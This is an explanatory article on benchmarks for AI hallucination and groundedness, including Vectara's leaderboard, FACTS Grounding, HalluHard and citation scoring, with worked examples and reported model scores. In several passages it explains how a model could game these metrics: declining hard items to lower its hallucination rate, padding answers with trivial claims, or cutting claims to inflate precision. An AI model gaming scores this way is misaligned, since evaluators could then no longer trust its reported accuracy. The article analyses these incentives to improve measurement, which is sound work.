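> You can return unused items within 30 days of delivery. You pay the return postage. We refund your original payment card within 10 working days of receiving the item. UK law also lets you cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason.

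| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Customers can return unused items within 30 days of delivery. | Supported |
| 2. The customer pays the return postage. | Supported |
| 3. The refund goes to the card the customer paid with. | Supported |
| 4. The shop pays the refund within 10 working days of receiving the item. | Supported |
| 5. UK law lets customers cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. | Absent |

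The fifth claim is true, but it fails because the policy does not mention the law. It would have passed if the shop had included a guide to consumer law among the assistant's documents. The evaluator therefore has to decide which documents count as the source before looking at any answers.

If the assistant had written "60 days" instead of "30 days", the first claim would be labeled "contradicted". A customer who believed that answer could miss the deadline, while one who reads about the 14-day right learns something useful. Contradicted and absent claims can differ a lot in the harm they do, so they are worth reporting separately, although many published rates combine them.

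If a single answer is scored and one in five of its claims is unsupported, the hallucination rate is 20% by claim and 100% by answer. OpenAI's contractors recorded a rate of 21% by answer for InstructGPT.

Neither rate determines the other. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers of five claims each, and 20 of the 500 claims are unsupported. The rate by claim is 4%. The rate by answer is 20% if the unsupported claims fall in 20 different answers, but 4% if they fill four answers. A shop that wants to know how many customers will read something unsupported needs the rate by answer, while a developer who wants to know how often the model goes wrong as it writes may prefer the rate by claim.

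Neither rate counts omissions. The assistant left out that the policy excludes sale items from refunds. If the lamp was a sale item, the customer will send it back expecting a refund that the policy does not offer, even though every statement about the policy was correct. The claim that failed the test might even get this customer a refund. To catch omissions, an evaluator has to add a separate check that the answer includes the facts the customer needs.

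### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software, runs one of the best-known tests of this kind and has published hallucination rates since 2023. The model being tested receives an article and instructions to summarise it in at most 20% of its original length, using only the information in the passage and without inferring anything. Instead of labelling each claim, Vectara's own detection model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares the whole summary with the article and gives it a single score from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5.

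This rate counts whole answers, so it contains less information than the table for the refund policy. A summary with one invented date counts the same as a summary with ten invented facts if both score below 0.5. The rate also depends on the threshold Vectara chooses. An answer like the shop's, with four supported claims and one absent from the source, might not score below 0.5.

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* originally used 1,000 articles, and in August 2025 it still described its task as summarising short documents. By then the top models' scores were too close for the test to separate them. Late that year, shortly after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Vectara introduced a new set of 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields including medicine, law, finance and technology. Vectara considers slightly more than half of them complex. One of its easy examples is a personal account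 of panic attacks, and one of its hard examples is a reference manual explaining how the voltages on a chip's pins determine its boot order.

When Vectara ran many of the same models on the new articles, the reported rates were much higher. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher for longer articles, so a set with more long and complex articles will produce higher rates even if the models have not become worse. Vectara also rewrote the instructions, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the rise came from the articles. Some of it could also come from the detector, HHEM, if long technical documents are harder for it as well as for the models it grades. Vectara's announcement does not compare HHEM with human labels on the new set.

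The lowest rate in the announcement was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's strongest model, had a rate of 13.6% and was not among the best 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%. If these rates are roughly right, at least one summary in ten from several of the most capable models of late 2025 contained something the article did not support.

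Vectara has a commercial interest in buyers worrying about hallucination. It builds HHEM into the retrieval service it sells, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending HHEM and a hallucination corrector to companies that want lower rates. The company also keeps the articles private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the grading. The leaderboard uses the commercial version of HHEM, though an open version exists. None of this shows that the rates are wrong, and comparisons between models on the same articles are probably more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Still, a buyer should not treat 3.3% as the error rate to expect on its own documents.

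### FaithJudge and RAGTruth

Vectara's own researchers have pointed out limitations in existing detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber et al., 2025) introduced an alternative, FaithJudge, which covers summarisation, question answering and turning structured data into text. FaithJudge uses a general language model as the judge and gives it examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' answers.

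In the refund case, people might first label answers from several other assistants, such as one that gave the deadline as 60 days and another that promised free return postage. The judge would see these labeled answers before grading a new one. Because they show which details of this policy models tend to get wrong, they would help the judge more than a general instruction to look for unsupported claims.

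The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports how the number of examples affected the judge's ability to catch bad summaries without failing good ones. With ten examples, the judge also saw human labels for the summary it was grading, so that result, which the poster marks with an asterisk, should not count as evidence of how well the judge does on new answers.

On the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate of 12 selected models, 6.3%, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7%. GPT-4.1 had 11.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16.1% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.7%. FaithJudge's main disadvantage is that someone must first label answers about each document, which is practical for a fixed benchmark but not for a company whose assistant reads new documents every day.

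RAGTruth, a dataset of model answers written from supplied documents, has more detailed human labels. Its annotators marked the exact unsupported words and recorded whether those words conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. In the shop's answer, an annotator would mark the last sentence, which is 18 of the 51 words. If the only error were "60" in place of "30", the annotator could mark just that word.

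Span labels are useful for showing an editor what to correct and for training an error detector. But the share of words marked is a poor measure of severity. The sentence about consumer law takes up over a third of the answer and probably helps the customer, while a one-word error in the deadline could cost the customer the whole refund.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) launched the FACTS Grounding benchmark with 1,719 examples, each made up of a document, a request about it and an instruction to rely on the document alone. The documents run up to 32,000 tokens and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The requests are for summaries, rewritten documents and answers to questions. One request is to summarise three kinds of complication in a French hospital's study of pregnancy in women over 40.

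The writers avoided requests that needed mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle a task such as working out from a contract how much a tenant owes, even if every necessary figure is in the text.

The benchmark uses several automatic judges, each of which passes a response only if the document and the request support every claim that needs support. The original version averaged the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a second version, which keeps the same requests but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, with revised instructions. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

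Using judges from different companies is meant to reduce models' tendency to favour their own output, but it may not remove it. Gemini and GPT models now act as judges as well as being scored, while Claude and Grok models are only scored. In December 2025, the top four models on the second version were three Gemini models and GPT-5. However, favouritism cannot explain the whole ranking, because GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% and OpenAI's older o3 only 36.2%, both well below Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.1%.

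The judges also check whether each response answers the request, because otherwise a model could get a high score by saying very little. Suppose a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The reply contains nothing false or unsupported, but it gives no reasons, so FACTS Grounding classes it as ineligible and counts it as a failure.

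The final score is therefore the share of responses that are both grounded and responsive. The remaining share is not a hallucination rate, because it also includes evasive replies and responses that the judges failed by mistake. The judges make enough mistakes to affect how the scores should be read. On 320 responses that people had also labelled, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdict matched the human label 76% of the time and GPT-5's matched 72%. Gemini passed 83% of the responses that people considered grounded, and GPT-5 passed 73%.

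If the judges were equally strict on the leaderboard, a model that always kept to its source would score only about 78%, the average of those two figures. The best score in December 2025 was 74.2%. The judges also passed many ungrounded responses, so by the same calculation a responsive model could score no lower than about 42%. Since o3 scored below that, either the judges' error rates are not exactly the same on the leaderboard or many of o3's responses were evasive. Even so, a score of 74.2% does not mean that the best model departs from its source a quarter of the time.

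### The FACTS suite

On 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) made FACTS Grounding one of four parts of a larger suite. It published 3,513 examples and kept a similar number private. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, holds the private examples and runs the tests. The overall FACTS score is the average of the scores on the four parts.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the other three parts. The Parametric part has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. Google's researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) all failed to answer correctly. The Search part gives every model the same search engine and questions that often require several steps. For one question, the model must identify three boxers from their Olympic records, then add up their birth years.

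The Multimodal part asks questions about images. People wrote a list of facts for each image and marked the essential ones. A response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. In one example, a model's description of a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was white when the lettering was black. The Multimodal part is close to a groundedness test with an image as the source, but it also checks for omissions. GPT models contradicted the facts less often than Gemini models but left out more of the essential ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with only 46.9%.

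These are the December 2025 results for six of the 15 models, in percent:

| | Grounding (v2) | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
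| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 50.4 |

The average FACTS score is a poor guide for someone choosing a model to work from documents. The Grounding score alone is more useful to, for example, a company that wants its contracts summarised. o3 has a higher FACTS score than Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because it recalls more facts and searches well, but it has the second-lowest Grounding score of all 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalls only about half as many facts as o3 but is nearly twice as likely to pass the Grounding test.

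That column also shows that newer models are not always better at this. Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 nearly 20 points below GPT-5. According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, in March 2026 GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's Grounding test with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.6% and Parametric with 78.9%. A Grounding score of 76.2% is close to the 78% or so that a perfectly grounded model would score if the judges' error rates carried over, so differences between the best models may soon be due more to the judges than to the models themselves.

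### Scoring citations

The tests above give the model a fixed source and compare the whole answer with it. An assistant that searches the web or a large document store often attaches citations to individual sentences, and an evaluator can score those citations. The evaluator has to check whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence it is attached to, and whether every sentence that needs support has it.

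Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, and citing a source that does not exist lowers the score. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing support that get it from their citations.

Suppose the shop's assistant had added citations to its four-sentence reply:

| Sentence | Citation | Source exists? | Source supports the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
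| Returns within 30 days | Refund policy | Yes | Yes |
| Customer pays return postage | Page on delivery times | Yes | No |
| Refund to the card within 10 working days | None | – | – |
| 14-day right under UK law | Government page with an invented address | No | No |

Two of the three cited sources exist, but only one supports its sentence, so citation precision is one third. All four sentences need support, but only one gets it from its citation, so citation recall is one quarter. Yet every sentence in the reply is true, and the refund policy supports the first three. Citation scores measure whether a reader could verify the answer by following the citations, not whether the answer is true or matches the documents the assistant had.

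Evaluations need to report precision and recall together. If the assistant had cited only the refund policy, and only for the first sentence, its precision would have been 100%, but its recall would still have been 25%. An assistant can raise recall by citing every document it has for every sentence, but many of those citations will be irrelevant, which lowers precision.

When a sentence contains more than one claim, it is safer to require its citations to support the whole sentence, or to split it into claims before scoring. The third sentence of the reply, for example, contains one claim about the card and another about the 10 days. If the assistant had cited a page that mentions only the card, an evaluator who gave credit for the citation would let an unsupported deadline through.

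The *HALLUHARD* benchmark of Fan and colleagues combines the first two checks, but separating the two kinds of failure is useful. A program can catch most invented web addresses by trying to open them, but someone has to read a real page to find that it does not support the sentence. Readers are also more likely to trust a working link to a respectable site without reading further.

Even perfect citation scores do not show that the source is right or current, or that the model used it when writing the sentence. The model may have written the sentence from memory and then found a page that supported it. This makes no difference to the shop's customer, but a developer checking whether the search step works would need to know.

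### Where the rankings change

Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding rank some of the strongest models differently. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the top four on FACTS Grounding in December 2025. At about the same time, both had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard, which placed them behind much smaller models. However, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than a Gemini 2.5 model on both tests.

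The difference in tasks is a plausible explanation for the disagreement. Vectara requires a concise summary and forbids inference. A small model that mostly copies sentences from the article will do well at that, while a stronger model that draws a reasonable conclusion from several facts can fail. FACTS Grounding requires longer responses to specific requests, so copying is less likely to be enough, and the judges fail any response that doesn't address the request. The detectors also differ, so some of the disagreement may come from the grading, but measuring how much would require running both detectors on the same answers.

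Tamber and colleagues used different documents and a different judge from FACTS Grounding, but the two sets of results agree fairly well for the few models that appear in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro score well above GPT-4.1 in each. Flash leads Pro by 0.4 points on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, while Pro leads by 4.3 on FACTS Grounding. A large gap like the one between Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 is more likely than a small one to hold up on a new set of documents.

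*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, last updated 4 August 2026) is a more recent and narrower test of whether models invent evidence for a metric that a long document does not contain. For example, an analyst might ask for a company's customer retention rate when the annual report never gives one. The benchmark has 204 questions and tests different positions in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but in an "agentic" set-up, in which a model typically works in several steps with tools, so its score may not be directly comparable.

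These scores are much higher than those on FACTS Grounding, and they are good evidence that some current models can notice when a document lacks a figure. They don't show that the same models avoid adding unsupported claims when they write a long summary of a document that contains the relevant facts.

### What evasive and short answers do to each score

Part of the disagreement between tests comes from how they treat a model that avoids answering or writes very little.

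| | The model refuses | The reply is vague | The reply is short but answers the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's hallucination rate | Left out of the rate; lowers a separate answer rate | Usually passes | Fewer chances to fail |
| FACTS Grounding score | Counts as a failure | Counts as a failure | Fewer chances to fail |
| Citation precision | No citations to score | No penalty | One safe citation gives 100% |
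| Citation recall | No sentences to score | Little that needs support | Fewer sentences to support |

Vectara's instructions give models a fixed sentence to use if they cannot summarise an article, and Vectara calculates the hallucination rate only on the articles each model summarised. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles if it summarised them all, a rate of 10%. If it declines 50 of the hardest articles, including 40 of those 100, it has 60 bad summaries out of 950, and its rate falls to 6.3%. Vectara reports the answer rate so that readers can notice this. Its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles, but the model in this example would still meet that threshold.

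On FACTS Grounding, refusing 50 requests out of 1,000 would lower a model's score by up to five percentage points. The other parts of the suite penalise abstention just as heavily. On Search, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 88.2% of the questions it attempted and Gemini 3 Pro on 87.6%, but Claude declined 16.9% of the questions and Gemini only 4.4%, so Gemini's overall score was more than ten points higher.

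HALC-Bench is different because the correct response is to report that the document does not contain the metric. A model that always gave this response would never invent evidence, but it would be useless to an analyst whose document did contain the metric. A buyer also needs a score for questions that the document does answer.

Answer length affects a model's score even when the model answers every request properly. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98⁵), and an answer with 30 claims has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰). A model that writes longer answers will therefore score worse on any test that fails a whole answer for one unsupported claim, even if each of its claims is just as likely to be supported. Vectara publishes the average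 length of each model's summaries, so readers can at least check whether the model with the lowest hallucination rate also wrote the shortest summaries.

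## Scoring long answers claim by claim

A user who asks for a biography, or for an explanation of a point of law, may get several paragraphs back. Usually no document comes with the question, so the evaluator can't check groundedness as in the refund example, and no reference answer written in advance could match every good reply. Marking the whole answer right or wrong doesn't work well either. Suppose a model writes:

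> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, sharing both with her husband Pierre.

An answer about Marie Curie might be mostly correct but say she shared both her Nobel Prizes with her husband, Pierre. He shared the physics prize in 1903 but died before she won the chemistry prize in 1911. If a grader marks the whole answer wrong, it scores no better than an answer about the wrong person, but if the grader marks it right, the error doesn't show in the results. A single grade is less informative for longer answers, since an answer of several pages will often contain a mistake. Evaluators therefore split long answers into claims and grade each one.

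### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues established the claim-by-claim approach with *FActScore* (2023). They asked models for biographies, split each one into short statements containing a single piece of information, and scored the model by the share of statements that Wikipedia supported. The version of ChatGPT available then scored only 58%.

A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind extended the method to other subjects in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their question set, LongFact, covers 38 topics. Their automatic evaluator, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), looks for evidence with Google Search instead of relying on one encyclopedia. On the Curie answer, it would work roughly like this:

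1. A language model splits the answer into claims. Here there are six: the place of birth, the year of birth, the physics prize, the chemistry prize, and one claim about Pierre's share in each prize.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Sharing both with her husband" becomes, for the second prize, "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Pierre Curie."
3. For each claim, the model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, five times in all.
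4. The model decides whether the results support the claim.
5. A program counts the verdicts. Five of the six claims have support, so the answer scores 83%.

The second step is easy to overlook, but if the model attaches "he" or "both" to the wrong person or thing, the evaluator grades a claim that isn't in the answer.

Both methods use a source as a stand-in for the truth. FActScore relies on Wikipedia and SAFE on Google search results, so a true but obscure claim can fail because the evaluator finds nothing about it. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE also reads only the short snippets on the results page, not the pages themselves. It may therefore mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote, or pass a false one when an ambiguous snippet seems to support it.

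These weaknesses matter little for well-documented subjects, which LongFact mostly asks about. But models have become good at those subjects, and the GPT-5 family has an error rate of around 1%, so LongFact can do little to distinguish new models. Most later tests of long answers still use variations of the scoring procedure.

### How much an answer ought to contain

The basic score is precision. If an answer contains *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones,

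P = S / (S + N).

A model can get a precision of 100% by making one safe claim and stopping. An evaluator who wants to prevent this needs some measure of recall, or how much of what the answer should have contained is there. Nobody can list every true and relevant fact about Marie Curie, so the SAFE researchers chose a number *K* of supported claims that a reader might reasonably want and gave full credit for reaching it:

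R = min(S / K, 1).

The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), and is 0 if the answer has no supported claims.

If K = 30, an answer with 17 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 17/20, or 0.85, and a recall of 17/30, or 0.57, which gives a score of 0.68. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 8 has perfect precision but a recall of only 8/30, or 0.27, which gives a score of 0.42, so the longer answer scores much higher despite its three unsupported claims.

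Whether it should win depends on the reader, and K is where the evaluator makes that judgement. The SAFE researchers used 64, the median number of claims in the answers they collected, and 178, the maximum. The same two answers score as follows at different values of K:

| K | 17 of 20 supported | 8 of 8 supported |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

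The short answer ranks first only if K, the number of facts the reader wants, is below ten. A high K therefore favours models that write a lot, and a score can't be interpreted without its K.

A high K also rewards guessing. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K).

As with the F-score on SimpleQA, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the answer with 17 of 20, that threshold is 34%, so a model could raise its expected score by adding a claim that is more likely to be false than true. Once the answer has K supported claims, another claim helps only if it is at least about as reliable as the rest of the answer.

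Precision alone has the opposite fault. Suppose the model deletes the ten of its 20 claims that it is least sure of, and these happen to include all three errors. Precision rises from 85% to 100%, and anyone who looks only at precision will conclude that the model has stopped hallucinating. But the reader has lost seven true claims, probably the most useful ones, since a model tends to be least sure of exact dates, figures and names. F1@30 reflects this loss, falling from 0.68 to 0.50.

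A model can also easily inflate its F1@K score with trivial claims, because all claims count equally. If it adds 13 trivial truths to the original answer, such as "Curie was a scientist" and "Curie worked in a laboratory", 30 of its 33 claims are supported and it scores 0.95. The answer takes longer to read but is no more useful.

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviewed 116 works on correcting hallucinations without retraining the model and concluded that correctness and informativeness must be measured separately. One method he covers, conformal factuality, scores each claim in a draft and then makes the answer less specific to limit errors. Huang notes that its guarantee about errors does not ensure an informative answer. He adds that when the only error is an unsupported modifier, a small local edit preserves more of the useful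 text. In the Curie example, changing "both" to "the first" corrects the error and keeps everything else. Deleting the claims about Pierre would raise precision just as much but would also remove a true fact.

Another way to account for length is to deduct points for it. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, awards points for meeting a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before the correction, GPT-5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9, but its answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's averaged 1,760. After the correction, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5, so the ranking depended on a penalty rate that is as much a matter of judgement as K.

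### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, released in February 2026, because long-answer tests had become too easy and SAFE could not read whole documents. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming.

Most of the legal questions come from an existing set that had been verified. One asks whether a court can admit testimony that the accused spoke of visiting his mother in a distant city the night before an alleged assault. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half well known (over 1,000 citations) and half obscure (5 to 30 citations). The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those of the British health body NICE. A typical programming task is to name five Scala libraries that do a particular job.

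Each test is a three-turn conversation. A second model plays the user, reading the conversation after each of the first two answers and asking a natural follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. Because the follow-ups depend on earlier answers, two tested models that start from the same question may get different second and third questions. This is more realistic than a fixed script but makes comparisons slightly less exact.

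For the first three fields, the judge extracts five claims from each answer, along with their references. It searches for each source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages. If the evidence isn't enough, it searches again, up to five times. It then checks whether the reference exists with the right details and whether its content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated.

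In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model stated that SimpleQA contains challenging questions on diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the right paper, but the claim is wrong because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge instead checks for three kinds of invention: installing a package that does not exist, importing something a package does not contain, and calling a function that does not exist or giving a real function an option it does not have. An answer with even one of these errors fails.

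These are the rates for some of the models, in percent:

| | Research | Medicine | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
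| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

The last column averages three rates scored by claim and one scored by answer, so the well-known 30% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is neither a share of claims nor a share of answers. On the three fields scored by claim, Opus with search averages 30.6% and GPT-5.2 Thinking with search averages 45.7%, a wider gap than in the published averages.

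The rates without search also look worse than they are. A model working from memory has to recall both a source and what it contains, which few experts could do for every sentence. GPT-5 fails on 92.8% of its medical claims, but many of the failed claims may be true statements attached to sources that do not contain them.

#### What web search changed

Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failures by about two thirds in research and medicine. It helped much less in law, and Opus did slightly worse with search in programming. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search halved failures in programming but slightly raised the failure rate in law. The benefit of search therefore depends on both the field and the model, which can't be seen from an average.

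For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately.

| | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented references but left many real ones that did not support the claim. With search, at least three quarters of Opus's failed claims and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2's cited a real source. A law firm or hospital that checks only whether its assistant's citations are real would miss most of the failures.

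Part of the explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, although the judge could. A model that had seen only an abstract had to guess at the details or leave them out. Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two models' content failures. If so, some of Claude's lead comes from choosing sources that are easier to read, which is sensible but not the same as reading difficult sources more accurately.

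#### Later turns, longer reasoning and obscure facts

In the fields that required citations, models failed more often in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, because each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. They found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn came up again later. This supports their explanation, but carried-over mistakes probably don't account for the whole increase, because most of the incorrect references did not return. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer detail, which is harder to support. In programming, models failed less often in later turns. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to fixing one function, which gave models less opportunity to make things up.

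Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions, but the rate didn't fall steadily with effort. It was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels tested. With more effort, both models wrote more detailed answers and cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

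HalluHard has no equivalent of K and instead draws a fixed number of claims from each answer. Fan and colleagues argue that this keeps the comparison fair between models that write a lot and models that write little. It stops a long-winded model from dominating the total, but a model that made five safe claims per answer would beat one that made twenty ambitious ones, even if the second gave readers many more true facts.

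In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure but real artworks and papers with invented ones. Models often declined to answer about the invented items and tended to answer wrongly about the real ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, but not enough to get it right. A buyer who tests an assistant by asking about a made-up court case may therefore overestimate how well it handles a real, minor one.

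### What developers report about their own models

HalluHard's questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. Developers have access to real conversations, so they can test new models on similar prompts. They publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's two main measures are the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one major factual error.

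OpenAI claimed significant advances in reducing hallucinations when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a news article on the launch, reported that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and that 44% fewer of its answers contained a major error. The article concluded that roughly one answer in ten could contain a hallucination, but the 9.6% is a share of claims, not answers. The share of answers with at least one wrong claim could be far higher, because an answer can contain many claims.

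For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and a grading model with web access. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures from the system card:

| | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Every answer with a major error contains at least one wrong claim, so if OpenAI pooled the claims from all the answers, GPT-5.2's answers must have averaged at least about seven claims each. The 5.8% figure is more relevant to someone who acts on whole answers, though it may leave out answers with only minor errors. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1 is larger than its improvement over GPT-5.

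GPT-5.2 Thinking also failed on 38.2% of HalluHard with web search and 53.8% without it. OpenAI's 0.8% and HalluHard's 38.2% can both be accurate. OpenAI's prompts resemble everyday requests, many of which a strong model can answer easily, while HalluHard's questions require specialised detail and a source for each statement. A claim can also be correct even if its citation doesn't support it. OpenAI's figure is the better guide for someone who wants a recipe or a summary of a famous novel. HalluHard is much closer to the work of a lawyer who needs citations, although it too is a selected set of questions.

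#### Conversations that users have flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The card reports how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, especially when the models had little time to reason. The card shows the rates only in a chart, and OpenAI expects them to be much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations prone to hallucination.

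Choosing questions this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but they both miss only 20 of the same questions. If a developer builds a test from the older model's 100 failures, the older model gets all of them wrong and the newer one gets 20 wrong. The newer model appears to make 80% fewer errors, even though the two are equally accurate. The effect on the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from Sol or from models with similar weaknesses. Users also report only the errors they notice, so the test probably has too few of the subtle mistakes that do harm because they go unnoticed.

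#### The GPT-6.1 Terra figures

GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model released in October 2026, shows the largest recent improvement. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports the error rates on an internal set of prompts designed to induce errors. The earlier model's rate at maximum effort, marked "about", is calculated from the reported fall of 18 percentage points.

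| | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum reasoning effort | about 22.3% | 4.3% |

Each row is a fair comparison, but going from the top left to the bottom right changes both the model and the effort. Adnkronos' *Al via GPT-6.1 Terra tra riduzione dei costi ed efficienza*, an Italian news report, presents the three published figures as a single decline to 4.3%. More than half of that apparent decline would have come from running the old model at maximum effort. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 avoids this problem by introducing curves that show results at each level of effort rather than a single score.

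Adnkronos describes the figures as the share of responses that contained factual errors, which would make them rates by answer, like the first of the two measures for Astra. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists Terra's documentation as an addendum to the Astra card, so OpenAI may well have used the same test of flagged conversations, but the press descriptions are too brief to confirm it. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that the result is specific to the benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations, so whichever test OpenAI used, 16.7% does not mean that one in six of Terra's ordinary answers is wrong.

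#### Claims without a starting point, and outside checks

Some announcements give only a relative improvement. In May 2026, according to a brief in Signal and Syntax (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. That could be a fall from 40% to 19% or from 2% to just under 1%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a doctor. If the figure compares the number of hallucinated claims rather than their share of all claims, much of the reduction could come from shorter answers. OpenAI could easily resolve this by publishing the number of claims per answer.

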